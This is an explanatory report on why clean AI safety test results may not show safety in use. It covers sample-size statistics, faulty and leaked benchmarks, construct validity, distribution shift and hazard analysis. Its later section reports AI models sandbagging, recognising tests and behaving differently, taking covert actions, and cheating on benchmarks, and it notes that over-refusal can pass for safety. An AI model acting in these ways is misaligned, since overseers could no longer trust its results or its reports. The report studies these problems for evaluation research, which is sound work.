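Test writers often produce several prompts by rewording one scenario. If the assistant handles one wording safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so ten wordings provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

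Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical results). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the pharmacy's 520 prompts are 52 scenarios in ten wordings each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the effective sample size is 520/1.9, or about 274. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent, almost twice the original figure. If all ten wordings of each scenario always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 52 and the exact upper bound would be 5.6 per cent.

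These adjusted bounds are rough, because the design effect comes from a formula for variances and the exact method requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary bound next to one from a statistical model that includes the clustering directly. The pharmacy also can't estimate ρ from the pass-or-fail marks of a clean run, since there are no failures to compare. It would have to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

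Sampling several replies to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. The 95 per cent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful replies. In one of the four cases, about half the samples were bad. Readers therefore cannot use the published figures to calculate the rate of harmful replies, which is the rate that matters most to users.

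### Eight test suites

The pharmacy's test is the same size as AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests and one of eight suites that Kaur audited. If a system has a 1 per cent harm rate, a test needs at least 299 prompts to bring the system's chance of a clean result below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight suites are that large. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the test needs 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. A system with that harm rate would get a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 per cent of the time.

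The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, AdvBench has a 22.6 per cent chance of showing a significant difference. The chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is called statistical power, and in this example it ranges from 14.9 to 59.3 per cent across the eight suites. Reaching the customary 80 per cent would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A suite can therefore give useful evidence that one model's failure rate is below 1 per cent but be too small to show that a new version is better than the old one.

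Kaur's audit used only the number of prompts in each suite, and its harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these limits but justifies the comparison because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about deployment. The results are best read as a check on sample sizes, not as a ranking of the suites.

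Kaur also looked at nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None gave the information needed to correct for clustering. Developers presumably already have these figures, so publishing them should take little effort.

### How far to trust the calculation

The formulas require approximately independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and a harm rate that stays the same throughout the test. They also assume that the harm rate is one of two exact values, although the real rate could be any value. Running more test prompts cannot show whether they resemble customers' messages.

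The paper is a single-author preprint, which matters more for the audit than for the formulas. Anyone can check the formulas with a calculator, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The bound for zero failures goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. The audit's percentages depend more on Kaur's choices, though the broad contrast between harms at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 10,000 would hold under other reasonable choices.

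The main open question is whether adaptive testing would let red teams find rare harms with much less effort than the formulas imply. If so, some tests that now seem infeasible would become feasible. Kaur doubts that this will happen when a model can recognise a test and adopt a single strategy for it, but offers no proof.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. American guidance for airliners called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could use the methods then available to show that complex software met such a target. They also concluded that better statistics would not help much, because the problem was a shortage of evidence.

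Their calculation starts with a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If an observer has no prior information about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance that it will run as long again without failing is therefore one half. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which is more than 100,000 years of running time.

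If we count conversations instead of hours, the pharmacy's chance of getting through a month of a million conversations without a harmful reply, after 520 clean trials, is roughly 520 in 1,000,520, or 1 in 1,900. This assumes that customers' messages are like the test prompts and that the committee knows nothing else about the assistant. The committee probably does know more, and a strong prior belief that the assistant is safe would improve the odds. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe it before testing starts.

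Finding and fixing faults is slow because frequent faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones for later. In one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

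A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. If the pharmacy's first test had found two harmful replies and its engineers had corrected them, the committee should not simply add together the clean trials from before and after the repair, because the repair changed the assistant. The earlier trials count only to the extent that there is reason to think the repair changed nothing else.

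A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give an estimate of about 92 per cent, well short of what an ultra-reliable system requires. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a clean test gives only somewhat more confidence than either alone.

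Industries have dealt with this in different ways. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a product had met one. Under British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, engineers could never assume that a safety-critical program failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, and had to get the rest of the required safety from separate protection. Similarly, the pharmacist's approval of dose changes reduces how reliable the online pharmacy's assistant has to be.

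### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

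Cars that are safer than human drivers will still sometimes kill people. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the test distance needed, when failures occur, to estimate the failure rate to within 20 per cent, and to show with 80 per cent power that it is 20 per cent lower than the human rate.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
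|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars' death rate were only 5 per cent lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference. Even these figures are somewhat low, because they were calculated as if the human rate were exactly known and unchanging.

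In 2016 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes but less than every figure for deaths. The comparison is approximate because RAND used national rates for all roads, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates.

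Waymo finds 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury than those drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. For crashes with any injury, the reductions are statistically significant for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and for most kinds of collision between vehicles. These reductions range from 48 per cent for rear-end collisions to 96 per cent for collisions at intersections. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, there were too few head-on collisions (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) to establish a difference. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference.

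Waymo made these calculations itself, though it bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data for others to check. The human injury rate is less certain than Waymo's because many crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo adjusts for this using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The reductions in serious injuries do not depend on that adjustment, and they are large enough that moderate errors in the human rate would not reverse them.

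The mileage also combines many versions of Waymo's software. In a mailing-list exchange that appears in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and noted that the reasoning assumes neither the system nor the way it is used changes. The old record therefore does not automatically apply to a new release. Waymo uses a separate safety framework and safety case, rather than this record, to decide whether each release is ready.

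Waymo accumulated most of its driverless miles after it had begun operating the cars on public roads. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain at release, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. The pharmacy could collect its evidence much faster, reaching 300,000 real conversations in about nine days at full volume. But its customers would bear the risk during those days, and someone would have to check the replies well enough to know that none was harmful.

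## Whether the test measures behaviour in use

The rule of three assumes that the grader marked every reply correctly. Its bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, but the pharmacy's committee needs to know what will happen with customers. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he says it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much about behaviour outside the test settings.

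Several problems can keep a test result from carrying over to use, and running more prompts of the same kind fixes none of them. The test items may be faulty, or the model may have seen the answers in training. The score may measure something other than the harm that matters. The prompts may not be representative of the messages users send. The model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

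### Faulty items and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model has to change the project's code without seeing the tests that decide whether the change is correct. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* justified the effort partly by the danger of underestimating or overestimating models in important risk categories.

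That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, in which at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem didn't mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one of them.

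OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample and the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, which would leave little room to measure improvement over the best published score at the time, 80.9 per cent. Choosing problems that a model often failed also made the audit likely to find tests that were too strict and overlook tests that were too lenient.

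OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent), while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of cases are unsolvable. The estimates differ because deciding whether a task is unfair takes some judgement.

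This time the errors ran in both directions. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The published scores also show that models passed broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, but if 27.4 per cent are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound. At least 7.7 per cent of the tasks must therefore be both broken and passed, and the engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 14.4 per cent. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solution could explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

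The direction of an error matters more to an approver than its size. In an inability argument, a test that rejects correct work is dangerous because it makes the model look weaker than it is. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but a quarter of the tasks reject every correct solution. A model able to do 75 per cent of such tasks would score about 56 per cent, and the safeguards would not apply. In a trustworthiness argument, the dangerous error is a lenient grader that lets harmful replies through.

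The same distinction applies to training on test items, known as contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies over 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, needed only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used a further model to check that it had not revealed too much. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores.

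Contamination makes a model look more capable, so in an inability argument it leads evaluators to overestimate the risk. In a refusal test, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on a public list of harmful requests may refuse exactly those requests but answer reworded versions.

Auditing a benchmark helps, and OpenAI notes that AI models have made it much cheaper, but reviewers can find only the kinds of fault they look for. Held-out items, which the evaluator keeps private, reduce contamination. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain sets of these items under controlled access. But outsiders cannot check a private test for faults. A developer who keeps adjusting a model to raise its score will also gradually fit the model to the test, even without seeing the items.

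All 520 replies passed in the pharmacy's test, so an audit of failures would have nothing to examine, and a pharmacist has to re-mark the passes. At two minutes a reply, this would take about 17 hours, which seems a small amount of work before the system handles a million conversations a month. The testers should also find out where the prompts came from. If the prompts came from a public set, the company that supplied the underlying model may have trained on them, and the pharmacy should write new ones.

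### A score for the wrong quantity

A benchmark with no faulty items can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of a model's school arithmetic, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation.

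Bean and colleagues also reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this problem. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522 that might introduce a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what they said it did, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

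These percentages are less exact than they look. A single main reviewer coded most papers, and when two people independently coded a sample of 46, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many that developers cite when they release a model. Peer-reviewed papers presumably explain their tests at least as well as company documents do, so the omission probably doesn't make the field look worse than it is.

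If two tests both measure refusal, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Among safety benchmarks for the same concept, the rankings often correlated only weakly.

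One test of social bias seems to measure reasoning instead. When models were ranked by how many of its questions they answered correctly, the rankings resembled those from reasoning tests more closely than those from other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark in the reports that accompany recent commercial models. Readers could therefore mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

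A weak correlation does not prove that a test is bad, because "refusal" is a loose term and two benchmarks may measure different aspects of it equally well. Desai and colleagues also left out tests with more than one turn of conversation. But an approver with two clean results under the same heading cannot assume that one confirms the other, because the tests may measure different behaviours.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful replies. In August 2025, OpenAI reported similar results from hallucination tests of Anthropic's Claude models. The models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which kept down the number of false statements, but their accuracy was still low when they did answer. Someone who saw only the count of false statements would have misjudged how far to trust an answer.

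Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises refusal rates and single-prompt tests on similar grounds. Its recommendations are based on the company's own experience, so it is better evidence of how these measures can mislead than of how often they do. One of its examples is a user who is thinking about suicide. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic regards declining to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself, though a refusal test would count it as a success.

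Single-prompt tests miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who seems to want help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people in a romance scam. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. The choice of format seems to matter, since Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked 15 models differently.

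The obvious remedy is to define the harm precisely and to count both harmful replies and unnecessary refusals. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to do this by measuring harm and excessive refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Combining the two rates into one number hides information that an approver needs, because two models with the same score can make different mistakes. Somebody also has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful reply, and that number will differ between a pharmacy and a chatbot that writes poems.

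If the pharmacy's assistant replied "please ask your doctor" to every message, it would pass all 520 prompts. A customer who has missed two days of heart medication and gets that reply on a Saturday night may come to harm, yet the reply would still count as a pass. The pharmacy should ask its pharmacists to write down, for each kind of question, what a good reply has to contain and which omissions are dangerous. Automated graders need the same instructions. Anthropic warns that an AI grader may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even though the rest of the reply is harmful. That would be a serious weakness in a pharmacy, where nearly every reply includes a warning.

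### Prompts from the wrong population

Even if the pharmacy's test items are sound and its scoring rule counts the right harms, the test covers only the kinds of message its designers chose to include.

Let h(x) be 1 if message x draws a harmful reply and 0 if it does not. Let Q be the population the test prompts came from, and P the population of customers' messages. The harm rate in the test is E_Q[h], the average of h over Q, and the harm rate in use is E_P[h], the average over P. A clean test result puts an upper limit on E_Q[h]. Kaur points out that it puts no limit on E_P[h] without an assumption that links P to Q, because all the failures could belong to a group of messages that is very rare in Q and very common in P.

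Suppose the assistant gives harmful advice whenever a customer asks about one medicine and forgets to mention another. If such messages make up 1 in 10,000 of the test population, the assistant has about a 95 per cent chance of passing all 520 prompts. But if they make up one in five of the customers' messages, the harm rate in use is 20 per cent, and the test result would not reveal it.

A committee can get a bound on E_P[h] if it is prepared to assume something about the two populations. One possible assumption is that no kind of message is more than k times as common in use as in the test population. It follows that

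E_P[h] ≤ k × E_Q[h],

because each harmful message counts for at most k times as much in the second average. With k at 10, the upper bound of 0.57 per cent from 520 clean trials becomes 5.7 per cent. In the example of the forgotten medicine, k is at least 2,000 and the bound is useless. Another possible assumption is that the test prompts are, on average, at least as likely to draw a harmful reply as customers' messages are. The original bound then applies to customers unchanged. This is the earlier warrant that adversarial prompts are harder than anything customers will send, and sincere but dangerous questions can still defeat it.

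Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts can differ from real use. She compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of conversations with language models. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A similarity score based on the words used gave 0.18 and 0.057, and a score from a neural network that represents the meaning of sentences gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks also overlapped considerably, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

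The comparison shows that a developer cannot assume a benchmark resembles ordinary use, but it has two limits. Some gap is inevitable, because harmful requests will always resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mixture of recipes, homework and small talk. The real queries were also samples of ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks match messages from people deliberately trying to cause harm, which are the ones that matter for catastrophic misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and she would rather the field built one than enlarged the existing benchmarks.

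Medicine has a well-documented case of a score that did not carry over to use. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would get 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model despite little independent evidence about it.

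Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Hospitals had presumably bought the model to find patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the patients it found in this group made up only 7 per cent of all those with sepsis.

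Epic disputed the findings, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of when sepsis begins. If so, the original tests measured the wrong quantity as well as using the wrong population. In 2022 Epic released a revised model with a more widely accepted definition, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic's original figures may have been accurate for the hospitals that supplied the data. Michigan's results came from one hospital, so they don't show how the model performed everywhere else. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needed results from its own wards.

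Sampling test items from real use is the most direct remedy. It works best for common messages and poorly for rare ones, and it covers only past use. Customers may write differently once they learn what the assistant can do, and attackers will change their methods when the old ones stop working. Even a realistic sample of messages doesn't show what people do with the replies. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which developers unexpectedly took longer to finish their work when they used AI coding tools, a result that testing the tools alone would not have revealed.

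The pharmacy is better placed than most because it already has years of customer emails. Its testers could take a random sample from several different months, remove personal details, and have the assistant answer the emails in a copy of the ordering system. They should add cases for small, high-risk groups, such as people on blood thinners, and weight the results accordingly. Some uncertainty would remain because those customers were writing to a person, and they might tell a machine less about themselves or trust it more.

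### Different behaviour under test

Faulty items, poor scoring rules and unrepresentative test conditions affect every kind of test. In AI evaluations, a model's performance also depends on how evaluators prompt it, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Even without deception, a test will understate what a model can do if the evaluator uses a poor prompt, allows too few attempts or withholds useful tools. This is called under-elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, although developers now build them into agents that can run programs and work for hours. NAAIMES offers outside evaluators specific guidance on running elicitation experiments, but they need time to follow it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, reported that it had four business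 days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reports that SecureBio follows a disclosure standard under which at least 20 are often considered necessary. A low score after four days is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than the same score after 20.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with, because more effort of the same kind may not overcome it. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. The models complied, while doing about as well as before on harmless questions. This shows that models can underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would choose to. That distinction matters less now than it did when Goemans and colleagues judged sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) needed a separate claim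 that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and it listed the possibility that this claim was wrong among the limits of its argument. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks a model might underperform because a person told it to, or of its own accord, perhaps to improve its chances of being released.

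Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens both kinds of safety argument because it can bias results in favour of approval. A model that recognises a capability test could hold back and look harmless, while one that recognises a behaviour test could follow the rules more carefully than usual and look trustworthy.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes training models to avoid covert actions, such as lying about what they had done or secretly breaking a rule. In the researchers' tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13 per cent of the time before training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took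 covert actions less often if it showed awareness of a test and more often if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

In an experimental training run from the same research, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. These figures depend on what the model writes while it reasons. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, in which case the true share is higher. It may also mention a test without changing its behaviour. The rise is therefore better evidence that training can increase awareness than of how common awareness is.

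Later accounts raise more concern but are less exact. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and it thinks this may happen more consistently than its researchers can detect. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen, however, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. These views are compatible, since a model could recognise many tests without having a long-term plan. An approver who relies on behavioural tests still has to worry about models recognising them.

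Some models not only recognise a test but exploit it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either figure robust. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so an approver who needs evidence that a model can't do something would be unwise to rely on the lower figure.

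Cheating does not always change a score so much. In March 2026 Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in Claude Opus 4.6's results on a web-search benchmark, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. Readers cannot tell how much cheating affected a score unless the evaluator counts the cheating runs and publishes the score before and after correcting for them.

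One remedy is to make tests more realistic, which should make them harder for models to recognise. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes similar simulations in which a model helps researchers at an AI company. Evaluators still need a way to measure whether the added realism makes tests harder to recognise, and Anthropic concedes that its current measures are imperfect. Better models may also notice smaller differences between a test and real use.

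A positive control is a system with a known fault or capability, used to test whether evaluators can find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built one for hidden capabilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Evaluators who tested the models without the password could have wrongly concluded that they lacked the capabilities. Further training on a few examples of correct work was often enough to recover the hidden capabilities fully.

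This result is encouraging for inability arguments, because it suggests that serious elicitation can defeat at least one kind of concealment. However, further training was less reliable without good examples, which could be a problem when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. The researchers also created the concealment themselves, and a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to unlock.

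For the pharmacy, under-elicitation depends mostly on how hard a determined customer might try to get the assistant to ignore its rules. Evaluation awareness is more difficult to address. The assistant sees one conversation at a time, so it can't recognise a test from the order of the prompts. But a message in the style of a well-known attack, from an account with no prescriptions or past orders, is easy to tell apart from a real customer's. The testers could give some accounts plausible histories, leave others bare, and send the same questions from both. If the assistant gives worse advice to the customers who look real, the original results were too favourable. If the replies don't differ, the committee has some reassurance, though both sets of accounts might have looked artificial.

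They could also build a positive control for this fault. An engineer would train a copy of the assistant to leave out interaction warnings only when an account has a long order history, then hide it among several normal copies. If the red team passes the faulty copy along with the others, its procedure cannot detect an assistant that behaves well only in tests, and the 520 clean replies are not evidence that the real assistant lacks the fault. If the team finds the copy, the committee knows only that the procedure can catch the version of the fault that the engineer built.

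## Hazards that no test covers

Even if the pharmacy's testers corrected their grader, sampled real emails and hid a faulty copy of the assistant among the good ones, they would still have studied only harmful replies. An assistant that always gives sound advice can still send one customer's medicine to another. Hazard coverage is the extent to which each identified hazard has evidence addressing it and the list of hazards can be trusted. It is separate from how well a system performs on the hazards in the test.

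If hazard i causes harm in a share rᵢ of conversations, and each occurrence does an amount of harm sᵢ, the expected harm per conversation is r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ and so on, with one term for each hazard. At best, the 520 clean replies put an upper limit on r₁, the rate of harmful advice. Another million clean replies would lower that limit but would not limit the rate of any other hazard.

Adding benchmarks helps only if they cover hazards that the existing ones miss, and people who write a benchmark can include only harms they have thought of. For example, AdvBench tests how a model responds to harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the model would change the wrong person's order.

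### Finding hazards before choosing tests

Before safety engineers choose tests, they describe the system and its context, and then list hazardous events. At the pharmacy, the description would include the model, the ordering software, the email inbox and the pharmacists. Hazardous events, which Feakins and colleagues define as events that can cause harm, would include a parcel of insulin going to the wrong house.

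For each event, the engineers trace possible causes and estimate severity and likelihood. Suppose 50,000 of the pharmacy's million monthly conversations end in a changed order, and 1 change in 10,000 affects the wrong patient. That makes five patients a month. The mistake is a nuisance if the product is a moisturiser, but it could be fatal if the product is insulin.

Engineers next choose controls. The best control removes the hazard, for example by giving the assistant no power to change orders. Where that is impossible or costs too much, engineers try to make the event rarer or less harmful. Some risk usually remains, and a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The engineers record all this in a hazard log. They now know what each control is supposed to achieve, so they can work out what evidence would show that it does.

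*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards: the services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist. To control the first, the system must find 95 per cent of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of the fire starting. To control the second, it must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A benchmark that measured only the share of images the network classified correctly would not show whether the alerts met the three-hour limit.

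A hazard analysis can also reveal a fault that an average score would hide. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the researchers counted how often the system recommended one. It did so in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the researchers changed the training to penalise large changes in dose, the system's figure fell to 8 per cent. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the comparison used past records, so it does not show how patients would have fared on the system's recommended doses.

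### Looking for unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding hazards that arise from how the parts of a system interact. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately, while older methods treat them as chains of component failures.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. A command is called a control action, and the analysts ask of each one when it would be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives four possibilities, which look like this when the pharmacy's assistant can pause a repeat order:

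- It fails to pause the order. A customer reports a severe reaction, and the next box arrives anyway.
- It pauses the order when it should not. A heart patient was only asking how pausing works.
- It pauses the order at the wrong time. The old medicine stops before a doctor has approved the new one.
- It pauses the order for the wrong length of time. The customer comes back from holiday and deliveries never restart.

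The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose a married couple share an email address, and the wife writes to pause "my tablets". The search finds both accounts, the assistant picks the first, which is the husband's, and the ordering software pauses his blood pressure medicine. Every part did what its designer intended, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that STPA can reveal losses of this kind. The analysts also have to consider correct commands that go wrong afterwards. For instance, the warehouse may already have packed the box. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists these as a separate group of scenarios.

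*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In its example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and the user wanted the meeting rescheduled.

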